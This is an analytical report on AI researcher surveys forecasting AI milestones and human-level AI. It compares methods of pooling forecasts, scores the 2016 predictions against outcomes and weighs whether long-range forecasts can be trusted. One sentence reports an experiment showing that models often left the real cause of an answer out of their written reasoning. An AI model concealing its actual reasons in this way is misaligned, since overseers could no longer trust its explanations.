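The two methods give nearly the same even-chance date but differ on the others. After 16 years, Ann's curve is at 80%, Bob's at 9% and Carla's at 1%. Ann's high figure raises the mean to 30%, well above the median of 9%, and Carla's is too close to zero to offset it. After 80 years, Ann's curve is at 100%, Bob's at 90% and Carla's at 36%, and Carla's low figure brings the mean down to 75%, well below the median of 90%.

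The mean curve therefore reaches a 10% probability earlier than the median curve and a 90% probability later. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the 2023 answers about HLMI, full automation and all four of the survey's occupations.

The median curve shows the forecast of a typical expert, who in this example is Bob, while the mean curve shows the forecast of someone who has no idea which of the three to believe and so counts their disagreement as extra uncertainty. It is sensible for a reader to use the mean this way, but misleading to call the resulting 10% date what "experts think", since it may come almost entirely from a few people like Ann.

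### The 2016 answers, combined in different ways

In the next table, the first row for each event gives the plain medians AI Impacts published for people who named dates. The averaged curves also include people who gave probabilities.

| Years from 2016 | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: plain medians | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| HLMI: averaged curves | 9 | 45 | No headline figure |
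| HLMI: median curve parameters | 16 | 42 | 90 |
| Full automation: plain medians | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| Full automation: averaged curves | 20 | 122 | No headline figure |

Including the people who gave probabilities, whose answers implied later dates, helped raise the forecasts from 40 years to 45 and from 90 to 122. Averaging alone does not explain the increases.

The third row is a better test of the method because it uses both halves of the sample. It comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey and reworks the 2016 answers for comparison. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers as before, then drew a single curve using the median $k$ and the median $\theta$. They had planned to average probabilities, but switched because earlier research had found this method more accurate and because outliers affect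 it less.

The even-chance date for HLMI moved by only three years, from 2061 to 2058, but the early part of the curve changed far more. The averaged curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, while the curve that Zhang and colleagues drew from the same answers gives 2%. HLMI had not arrived by then, and how well the experts did on that point depends on which curve is treated as their forecast.

The early date for full automation depends even more on a minority of respondents. The averaged curve reaches a 10% chance within 20 years, but the median answer from respondents asked about that period was 0.01%.

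The method of median parameters can produce a curve that resembles nobody's forecast, because the median $k$ and the median $\theta$ may come from different people. This may have happened with the milestone about beating professional testers at all Atari games. Both halves of the sample had put a 50% chance ten years away, and the averaged curve put it 8.8 years away. But the method of median parameters put it in late 2033, more than 17 years after the survey.

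### Where the respondents studied

A combined forecast also depends on who is in the sample. In 2016, the combined forecast for HLMI was 30 years among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. These figures came from averaging the curves of only 68 and 64 people, respectively. For the two countries with the most respondents, the forecasts were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

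If the survey had included only these two regions, the headline estimate could have been anywhere from 30 to 74 years, depending on how many respondents came from each. The actual estimate of 45 years partly reflects who published at two conferences in 2015, and the mix of nationalities there has no obvious bearing on when machines will outperform people.

The gap was not the same for every question. The table gives averaged-curve dates from Grace and colleagues for an even chance of automation.

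| Years from 2016 | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian and North American respondents almost agreed about truck drivers, and Europeans gave the earliest dates for machines taking over AI research, so Asian respondents were not the most optimistic on every question. They differed most from North Americans on the broadest questions, where people had the least evidence and general attitudes to technology may have mattered more.

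Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2019. Their regression implies that people who had studied in Asia gave dates about 38% closer than people who had studied in North America. (The paper's text says 49%, apparently because they read a log-scale coefficient as a percentage.) They warn that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. By 2023 the gap between Asia and all other regions combined was 11 years, which suggests that the difference had shrunk since 2016, although the two comparisons are not quite the same.

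Other changes to the sample have mattered less. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. When Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again, people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply. But in 2016, the 49 people whose answers they could match had given an even-chance date of 2062, only four years later than the full sample.

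### What the fitted curves get wrong

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers in 2024 and began with the curve fitting. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so matching any two of a person's three answers fixes the third. If Bob gives 16 years for a 10% chance and 40 years for an even chance, the curve must put a 90% chance at about 80 years. If he believes the 90% figure is 200 years, no gamma curve can match all three answers.

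The curve then can't match every answer, and minimizing squared error is a poor way to choose which one it misses. One survey respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance that the event would take longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. The squared error is about the same as for changing a 50% forecast to 60%, because both are off by about ten percentage points. As a result, the worst-fitting point in the bad cases was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

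Adamczewski recommends measuring the error with the *log loss* instead:

$$-\bigl[p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the person's answer and $q$ is the probability on the fitted curve. Compared with a perfect fit, the log loss penalizes the change from 90% to 99.98% about 26 times as heavily as the change from 50% to 60%.

Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's answers. The new curves are clearly better for showing what each respondent believed, but they hardly changed the combined forecast. More than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor, though most were acceptable, and Adamczewski could not fully explain why the poor fits had so little effect on the combined forecast.

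### Mean, median or odds

The choice between mean and median made a much larger difference. Adamczewski also considered the *geometric mean of odds*, which gives more weight to forecasts near 0% and 100%. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. This method multiplies the odds from $n$ people, takes the $n$th root, and converts the result to a probability.

Suppose one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. The ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first expert becomes more confident that the event won't happen and lowers the estimate to a tenth of that, 0.1%, the ordinary mean only drops to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

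That is an advantage if the expert has good reasons for saying 0.1%, and a drawback if the expert just means "very unlikely". The survey answers contain many very small numbers, and few respondents can have had grounds for distinguishing 0.1% from 1%. Many respondents also answered 0% or 100%, and even one answer of 0% makes the product of the odds zero, which makes the combined forecast zero too.

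One way around this is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1%. But the result depends heavily on the cutoff. When Adamczewski set it at about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean, so using the ordinary mean on these data is a little like limiting every forecast to that range. Adamczewski considers that too strict, since half of the respondents were asked for dates at exactly those probabilities.

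Adamczewski settled on the median, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, and called the ordinary mean a reasonable option. The main reason was convenience, because the median gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities at each year or the years at each probability.

When experts are split into two camps, the median doesn't describe a typical expert, and it can shift sharply if a few people change their answers. Opinion was split this way about full automation. For 2080 and 2100, the 2023 respondents formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. If 51 of 100 people say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2%. If two people then switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98%, while the mean rises only from 49% to 51%.

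### Merging two answers that contradict each other

Adamczewski's other large change was to combine the forecasts for every task with those for every occupation, pooling the two groups' answers with equal weight and taking the median.

| 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI), averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
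| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The original paper gives 2116 for an even chance of full automation. Adamczewski's new code gives 2110.)

The merged 80% date is earlier than either of the dates that went into it because it was calculated with the median, which is not affected by how far away the late answers are. Merging alone could not have made it earlier, since an average of two curves always reaches 80% between the dates when the two curves do. The 2103 date therefore does not suit a reader who accepts the merger but prefers the mean.

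One argument for merging is that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do, and when a paper offers two, they can pick the one that suits them. In practice they have mostly picked the earlier one. Adamczewski also points out that Grace and colleagues already combined people who gave dates with people who gave probabilities, and those groups disagreed too. If averaging over one effect of wording is acceptable, it is hard to object in principle to averaging over another.

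Dates and probabilities are two ways of asking about the same event, but tasks and occupations may be different events, since Grace and colleagues call the relationship between them "debatable". If the questions do describe the same event, at least one group has badly misjudged it, and the midpoint between a good answer and a bad one is not necessarily better than the good one. Equal weighting is also arbitrary, because it depends on the survey having two versions of the question, and a third version might have moved the result by decades.

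The merged curve is easier to defend as a guess about the future than as a report of what experts believe. Someone who cannot tell which wording worked better has good reason to weight the two halves equally, but someone who thinks that naming the hardest jobs made people consider the question more carefully should give more weight to the later dates. Reporting 2073 as expert opinion leaves out how much the forecasts depended on the question, which is the most important fact about them.

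Adamczewski's least controversial suggestion was to show how widely the experts disagreed. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Earlier charts had shaded a narrow band around the average curve. The band showed only how precisely the survey had estimated that average, but casual readers could easily have mistaken it for the range of expert opinion.

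### Whether the milestones can pick a method

In the averaged curves from 2016, 20 of the 32 milestones had at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. AI had demonstrated 10 of those 20 by December 2026, and 3 of the other 12. On the generous count, the figures are 19 of 20 and 9 of 12. The averaged curves therefore contained some information about which tasks AI would achieve first.

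The next table compares them with the plain medians. A forecast counts as right if it gave a milestone at least a 50% chance and AI reached it, or less than a 50% chance and AI did not reach it.

| Forecast | Milestones with at least an even chance within ten years | Right, strict count | Right, generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians of people who gave dates | 28 | 15 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| Averaged curves, both groups | 20 | 19 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
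| Medians of people who gave probabilities | 16 | 21 of 32 | 18 of 32 |

The averaged curves come second on both counts, while the other two rows swap first and last place. The ranking mostly reflects how optimistic the forecasts were. On the generous count, someone who said yes to every milestone would have got 28 right and beaten all three. The rows also use different people's answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the method.

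Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers in a different way, which allows a cleaner comparison for two milestones. For poker, the averaged curve gave a 50% chance that AI would reach the milestone by about the start of 2020, while their method put that date at mid-2021. For Atari, the dates were early 2025 and late 2033. AI reached the poker milestone in July 2019 and the Atari one in March 2020, so the averaged curve was closer both times. But these were among the first milestones that AI reached, and testing only on early successes favors whichever method gives earlier dates.

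They also checked how many milestones their curves implied would be met by the start of 2022. The expected number was 3.9, with a 95% range of 1 to 7, and they counted two. A count of five, the number of milestones with convincing evidence from 2021 or earlier, would also have fallen within that range, so the check could hardly have failed.

A better test would combine every respondent's original answers by each method and score the resulting curves year by year. That test would still be limited, because the methods differ most in their 10% and 90% dates, and 32 related milestones provide few independent tests of those dates.

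There is one mathematical argument for the mean that does not depend on any verdict. If $p_i$ is each person's forecast, $\bar{p}$ is their mean and $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0), then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y)^2 = (\bar{p} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar{p})^2.$$

The left side is the average Brier penalty of the individual experts, and the first term on the right is the penalty of their mean forecast. The last term measures their disagreement and cannot be negative, so the mean forecast never does worse than the experts' average. After 16 years, for example, Ann, Bob and Carla would have an average penalty of 0.22 if the event had not happened and 0.62 if it had. Their mean forecast of 30% would have a penalty of 0.09 if it had not happened and 0.49 if it had.

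The median has no such guarantee. Bob's 9% would get a penalty of only 0.01 if the event had not happened, but 0.83 if it had. The mean is therefore safer for someone who expects to be judged by Brier score and doesn't know which expert to trust. It can still be a poor forecast, because it is guaranteed only to score at least as well as the experts do on average, and they may all be wrong in the same direction.

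## Whether the 2016 accuracy was skill

Levermore and Alexander both rated the 2016 forecasts favorably in 2023, but forecasters can do well by luck. Later surveys can help check this because they put the same or similar questions to similar people. Someone who knows roughly when AI will manage a task should give about the same date in 2022 as in 2016, unless there has been news, and should notice if AI has done the task in the meantime.

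### The surveys of 2019 to 2024

Zhang and colleagues ran the first of these surveys in the autumn of 2019. They wrote to all 2,652 people who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS) and analyzed forecasts from 296 of them. Each person gave forecasts for three milestones, drawn from 18 of the original 32 and four new ones. The survey asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", not when it would become feasible. This wording makes the answers easier to check, and should also make the dates later, since some lab has to want to do the task. The team also wrote again to the 352 people from 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers.

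Katja Grace's team repeated the 2016 questionnaire in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. They kept all 32 milestones, whether or not AI had already reached them.

| Survey | Respondents | Who received it | Milestones | Even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | NIPS and ICML authors | 32 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 22 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | 32 | 2060 |
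| 2023 | 2,778 | Authors at six venues | 39 | 2047 |

The 2019 date is for when machines together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. This is a lower standard than HLMI, which covers every task and is the standard for the other three dates.

Grace's team ran a fourth round in 2024 but appears not to have published the results. In July 2025, Grace wrote that they "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's question on an online forum, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The AI Impacts FAQ still listed the results as forthcoming on 31 October 2025. A review from April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), gives the HLMI date from the 2023 survey and no newer one.

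### Alexander's case against the forecasters

The 2022 survey made Alexander doubt that the 2016 respondents had known much. One reason was that its respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. The median forecast was 2025 for writing quicksort in Python and for grouping unfamiliar images, both of which Alexander dates to 2021.

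Perhaps respondents assumed that every task on the list was still unsolved. Alexander answers this with a second group of milestones, which AI reached just after the survey closed. He and two other judges credited ChatGPT, released that November, with five more milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away. By mid-2023 Alexander counted nine milestones as reached, and AI had reached eight of them before the date by which respondents gave it even a 10% chance of doing so.

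The dates had also moved. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone slipped by three years. If people had been naming a real date, it should have stayed put on average, and if they had been naming a comfortable distance from the present, it should have slipped by six. Finally, the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which it did. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.)

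Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for how hard a task seems. They give about three years for a task that sounds easy, five to ten for a middling one, and about 50 for a hard one, whatever year it is. This habit happened to produce roughly the right dates in the 2016 survey and bad ones in the 2022 survey.

The race milestone is an example of this. In 2016 the median respondent thought a two-legged robot had an even chance of outrunning the fastest people within ten years, and one did so in April 2026. In 2022 the median was again ten years, which moved the forecast to 2032.

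### Tasks that AI had already done

By the dates used in this report's tables, AI had reached five of the milestones before the 2022 survey: poker, all the Atari games, grouping images, building a 3D model from a video, and quicksort. Respondents still predicted that all five were three to five years away. The word "feasible" is ambiguous in many of these questions, but that doesn't explain the error, because anything a lab has already done is feasible.

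The questionnaire may have misled some people, though. In the wording that Grace and colleagues published, the Atari question about novices still compared AI with a program that beat testers on 47% of games, a result from 2015. The LEGO question cited a 2016 robot that could join single large bricks. A respondent who didn't follow game-playing research could reasonably have assumed that such notes described the state of the art. The form also asked for the number of years until a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. A few people entered "0 years" for all three, but that is an odd way to say that something has already happened.

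None of this explains the poker answer very well, since that question had no background note. A simpler explanation is that respondents received their tasks at random, so someone who works on medical images may have answered the poker question without having heard of Pluribus. If so, the medians partly reflect guesses by people outside the relevant specialty, which is a reason to trust both the 2016 and 2022 medians less.

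The ChatGPT comparison is weaker than it looks, because only one of Alexander's five milestones is a clear case. The five are sorting long lists, explaining a machine's moves, and three kinds of question answering. The first two count as met only if the wording is read loosely. In the comments on Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, one participant in the grading objected strongly to counting language models for the sorting task. Two of the question-answering milestones require the system to find its answers on the internet, which the first ChatGPT could not do. The clear case is giving good answers to questions with no settled answer, which respondents thought was ten years away and which took about four months.

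The forecasts also missed developments in 2023, so the evidence against them is more than one clear case. Chatbots with web search arrived that year, although respondents had expected the other two question-answering milestones to take about five years. GPT-4 met the essay milestone in March 2023, two years before the median date. Alexander was right that respondents missed what language models were about to do, although he gave ChatGPT itself too much credit.

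### Did the distances stay the same?

The median slip of three years is exactly halfway between the zero years that a fixed date would produce and the six that a fixed distance would produce, but few milestones slipped by about three years. Eleven slipped by five years or more, roughly in line with a fixed distance. Eight slipped by only one year, and five moved earlier, by between one and 29 years.

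For each of the eight milestones that slipped by one year, the median forecast was ten years away in 2016 and five years away in 2022, so the predicted date moved from 2026 to 2027. Across all 32 milestones, the median distance also fell from ten years to five. Alexander is right that people like round numbers, but respondents did not keep choosing the same one. Over six years, they shortened their forecasts by about five, which is close to what someone with a real date in mind would do.

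Forecasts for the hardest tasks changed the most. The forecast for the Putnam competition fell from 35 years to five, for proving publishable theorems from 50 to 15, and for writing a bestselling novel from 30 to ten. AI met the Putnam milestone in December 2025, a little before the new forecast of 2027. If respondents had judged the Putnam only by how hard it sounded, they would have had no reason to move their forecast 24 years earlier.

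Some slippage is also reasonable. A forecaster who gives an even chance by 2021 and finds in 2022 that nothing has happened has to name a later date. For laundry, the 2016 medians were 5.5 years for an even chance and 10 years for a 90% chance. On a straight line between the two, the chance of success within six years was about 54%. Someone who still believed this forecast in mid-2022, and had learned only that no robot could yet fold that well and that fast, would look for the time by which half of the remaining 46% is used up:

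$$F(t) = 0.54 + \frac{0.46}{2} = 0.77, \quad \text{so } t \approx 8.6 \text{ years}.$$

This gives a new date of about the start of 2025, three years later, even if nobody changed their mind. The 2022 respondents said 2027, a slip of five and a half years, so more than half of that slip needs no special explanation. Five of the 11 milestones that slipped the most had passed or were just reaching their even-chance dates, and AI had not clearly met any of the five: laundry, phone banking, factoid questions, sorting, and Atari after 20 minutes of play.

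The other large slips support Alexander better. The median forecast was ten years in both surveys for the race, for playing a random new game and for questions with no settled answer. It fell from ten years to nine for explaining a machine's moves, and rose from 8.5 to ten for Go.

All of these comparisons are between different groups of people, since only 45 of the respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. The best test of whether individuals keep predicting the same year, or the same number of years away, comes from the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues matched across surveys. They did neither. In 2016 they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, and about three years later they had moved that date back 14 years, to 2076. The shift is not statistically significant in so small a group.

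The rest of the 2019 survey does not fit the fixed-distance theory well. Under that theory, every milestone should have slipped by a little over three years, and by more once the question was about public achievement. Instead, 13 of the 18 repeated milestones moved earlier. The date for beating professional testers at Atari moved from late 2033 to 2024. This was much closer to the actual date but still too late, since DeepMind announced the result only about half a year after most people had answered.

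HLMI does not fit either. A constant distance of 45 years would have given 2067 in 2022, and respondents said 2060.

The theory describes perhaps a third of the answers, and it helps explain why the 2016 dates turned out well. Fifteen milestones each had a median forecast of exactly ten years, and on the generous count AI had reached 13 of them by December 2026. Respondents who answered "ten years" for anything that seemed moderately hard would have got this result without knowing much about any of the tasks. If progress had been half as fast, the same answers would have been much too early.

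### Expected and actual order

Guessing the overall pace correctly by luck would not put the tasks in the right order, so the order is a better test of what respondents knew. Levermore's comparison with shuffled dates had already suggested in 2023 that they knew a little about the order.

The outcomes as of December 2026 allow a fuller test. Take any milestone that AI has demonstrated and any that it has not, and see which of the two the 2016 respondents had dated earlier. They put poker before laundry, which was right, and Angry Birds before transcription, which was wrong. With 13 demonstrated milestones and 19 others there are 247 such pairs. The median dates had 100 of them in the right order and 88 in the wrong order, with 59 tied. Counting each tie as half right gives

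$$\frac{100 + 59/2}{247} \approx 52\%,$$

and tossing a coin would give 50%.

The next table repeats the test for the people who gave ten-year probabilities and for the 2022 dates. The last column compares the milestones reached on the generous count with the four still marked "not shown". For 2022, that column leaves out the five milestones that AI had already reached.

| Forecast | Right order, demonstrated against all others | Right order, reached on the generous count against not shown |
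|---|---|---|
| 2016, median dates | 52% | 67% |
| 2016, median ten-year probabilities | 62% | 73% |
| 2022, median dates | 60% | 78% |

Every figure is above 50%, so the respondents probably knew something, though not much, and the evidence for it is weak. A random order would do at least as well as the figures in the middle column about 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the row. It would do at least as well as those in the last column about 4% to 11% of the time, but that column is based on only four milestones. The rows are also not independent tests, because they share the same outcomes.

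The rank correlation between the 2016 dates and what happened is also low, at 0.11, with the demonstrated milestones ranked by year and all the others tied for last place. Alexander's figure of 0.1 to 0.2 was for the 2022 forecasts only, so the 2016 survey, which had looked so much better in 2023, was no better at predicting the order of the milestones.

The middle column is somewhat unfair to the respondents because it treats tasks that labs ignored the same as tasks they tried and failed. Respondents forecast feasibility and weren't asked whether labs would lose interest in games. In the same comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore guessed, with little confidence, that leading labs would have had a 40–50% chance of finishing two of four neglected tasks if they had tried them a year earlier. The four tasks were Angry Birds, Atari after 20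 minutes, laundry, and Go from few games.

Leaving out one milestone, the Putnam competition, would also raise the 52% to 56%. The 2016 dates did better within the group of 13 demonstrated milestones. Of the 72 pairs of these that AI reached in different calendar years, the dates put 35 in the right order and 17 in the wrong order, with 20 tied. Respondents were right that poker and image grouping would come early and that the Putnam would come late. They had little idea of the order of the tasks in between and gave most of them the same date.

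### How the answers moved in 2023

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecasts moved the other way, toward earlier dates. Grace and colleagues report that the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for a 10% chance from 2029 to 2027. Of the 32 repeated milestones, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier.

Neither the change of sample nor the format of the question explains this. Respondents from the four added venues gave HLMI forecasts that differed from the others by only about a quarter of a year. People who gave probabilities in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, later than those who gave dates, but still sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

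The forecast date for HLMI shifted by 13 years in 14 months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that time, and respondents who had not expected them were right to revise. But those systems came out of the respondents' own fields, and most of the techniques were public before the 2022 survey. Respondents seem to have learned about progress in language models at about the same time as everyone else. The HLMI date also moved 13 times as far as the average milestone, which is odd because the news was mainly about what AI could already do.

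### Early results for the 2028 forecasts

Grace and colleagues single out three tasks to which the 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance by 2028. The first was to build a website that takes payments, from specifications and without further human help. Coding agents did this routinely by late 2026, although a person still had to open the account with the payment company. The second was to download an open language model and fine-tune it to score better on a benchmark. Agents did this in PostTrainBench, a December 2025 test in which they had ten hours on a single chip. The third, to produce a new song that listeners would take for a particular artist's, is still only probably feasible. Agents managed two of the three tasks with two years to spare, which suggests that the forecast dates were, if anything, too late.

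Respondents to the same survey expected AI to do at least 15 other tasks no later than these, but those tasks are less useful as tests because AI had already done about half of them. Respondents were still giving future dates for poker in October 2023, more than four years after Pluribus beat professional players.

The tasks they expected later are more revealing. Of the 33 tasks they gave an even chance of being achieved within ten years, the one they expected last was finding and fixing a security flaw in a widely used open-source program from a one-sentence instruction. In August 2025, the finalists in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did essentially this. Their autonomous systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced patches for 11.

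Mathematics was again the largest miss. Grace and colleagues note that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable theorems or solved a long-standing open problem. By December 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems but had not written a bestselling novel. The survey's open-problem task was to solve one problem from a list of famous unsolved ones without further human input. OpenAI's release of October 2026 came close, but it is debatable whether any of the problems it solved was famous enough. The Riemann hypothesis was certainly famous enough, but AI needed an expert's guidance to solve it. Even so, respondents had given AI only an even chance of completing the task within 27 years, by around 2050.

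Respondents have done better so far on a question about explanations. Sixty-one percent said it was unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices. Anthropic's experiment with hidden hints showed that models in 2025 still often left the real cause of an answer out of their written reasoning.

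## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range dates

The argument for trusting the 2016 survey's date of about 2061 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) assumes that the respondents forecast the ten-year milestones accurately, that they did so because they understood the field, and that people with that understanding can forecast decades ahead as well as ten years ahead. The record gives little support to the first two assumptions, since the ten-year forecasts scored about as well as giving every milestone a 50% chance, and the order of the dates was only slightly better than random. Even an excellent ten-year record would not show that the respondents could forecast 45 years ahead.

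Errors that are too small to notice over ten years can become large over 45. If everything takes a fifth longer than forecasters expect, a milestone expected in ten years arrives two years late, which is hard to detect when nearly half of the verdicts are open to dispute. HLMI, expected in 45 years, arrives nine years late. This assumes that forecasters misjudge the pace by the same factor throughout, but that factor could change.

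### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports their accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants, 0.18 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the participants had some skill at forecasting over about three years.

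Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

This is a particular problem for the 2061 date. In 2016, respondents had no measured trend to extend for "every task", so they had to rely on judgment, which added little in the tournament.

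Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across this question and three about AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on these AI questions, but not across the tournament as a whole.

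Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Moving all of a forecaster's dates in the same direction can't correct forecasts that are too late for one technology and too early for another.

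### Forecasts over ten and twenty-five years

There is little evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, found it hard to learn much from past attempts in its review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Most did not include probabilities, and few could be compared with forecasts from a simple method. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The 2016 survey avoids most of these problems, but it is too early to check its long-range answers.

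One long-range AI forecast can now be checked. The most common answer in Donald Michie's poll of the early 1970s, "more than fifty years", turned out to be right. But that answer has no upper limit, so it doesn't show that the respondents could have predicted a specific date.

The best numbers come from Philip Tetlock's work. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. The table compares their Brier scores (lower is better) with the score from always forecasting the base rate, if it had been known in advance.

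| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists were more accurate on nuclear weapons at every range, but not on borders. Accuracy also declined more slowly for nuclear weapons, where specialists had an early advantage. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that short-range skill carries over to longer ranges.

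The evidence is weaker than the table suggests because four of the five cases in which a country went nuclear happened within ten years of the forecast. That count includes Pakistan and North Korea once for each year of the survey. The specialists' good 25-year score therefore comes mostly from events in the first decade and from the many countries whose nuclear status didn't change.

Border changes are a better test of the later years, because four of the nine happened after the first decade. The forecasters' score was about 36% lower than the base-rate score at ten years, but only about 12% lower at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated from three data points and estimated that border forecasts would become no better than always saying 50% just after fifty years.

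The study is also small, and the forecasters had only about a minute for each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. HLMI would be unprecedented, so it is much harder to forecast than whether a border will move.

One specialist's reasoning from 1997 also suggests why nuclear weapons were easier to forecast than HLMI. The specialist wrote that "India and Pakistan are on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. The science of building a bomb was well understood, and the governments likely to try were known. In 2016 nobody knew how to build HLMI, so researchers could not look for a program that was nearly finished.

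### The same short-range record can fit very different dates

Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most were junior, and half expected HLMI, as defined in the 2016 survey, by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion).

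People who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate in their 2025 forecasts than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy on the 2025 forecasts therefore doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' HLMI dates.

Two people can agree about how fast test scores will rise and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A large part of their disagreement is about how much of human work the tests capture.

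The 2016 survey has the same gap. Someone could have dated all 32 milestones perfectly without knowing how long AI would take to get from those tasks to every task. The 2061 date depends mostly on that length of time, which scoring the milestones doesn't test.

### Dates given in 2026

Forecasts made ten years after the survey range from the next year or so to the second half of the century. Some of the latest dates come from a panel of AI researchers, economists and others in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Some of the earliest are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a similarly early forecast the same month, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65%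 shot* (2026).

| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even chance by about 2061 |
| 2016 survey, AI researcher | Machines can do the job better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2066 |
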